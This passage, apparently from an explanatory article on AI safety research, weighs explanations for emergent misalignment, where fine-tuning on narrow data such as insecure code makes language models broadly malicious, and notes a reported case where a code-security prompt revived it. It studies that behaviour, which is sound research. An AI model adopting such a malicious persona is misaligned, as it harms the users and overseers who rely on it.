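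New cases can also help us choose between descriptions of the cause of emergent misalignment. "Training on insecure code" gives no reason to expect the same effect from training on unpopular tastes in music. "Training that fits a malicious assistant" correctly predicted that one sentence about malice would help with three different data sets. But this second description gave no reason to expect that a prompt about code security would bring the misalignment back, which Tan and colleagues call surprising.
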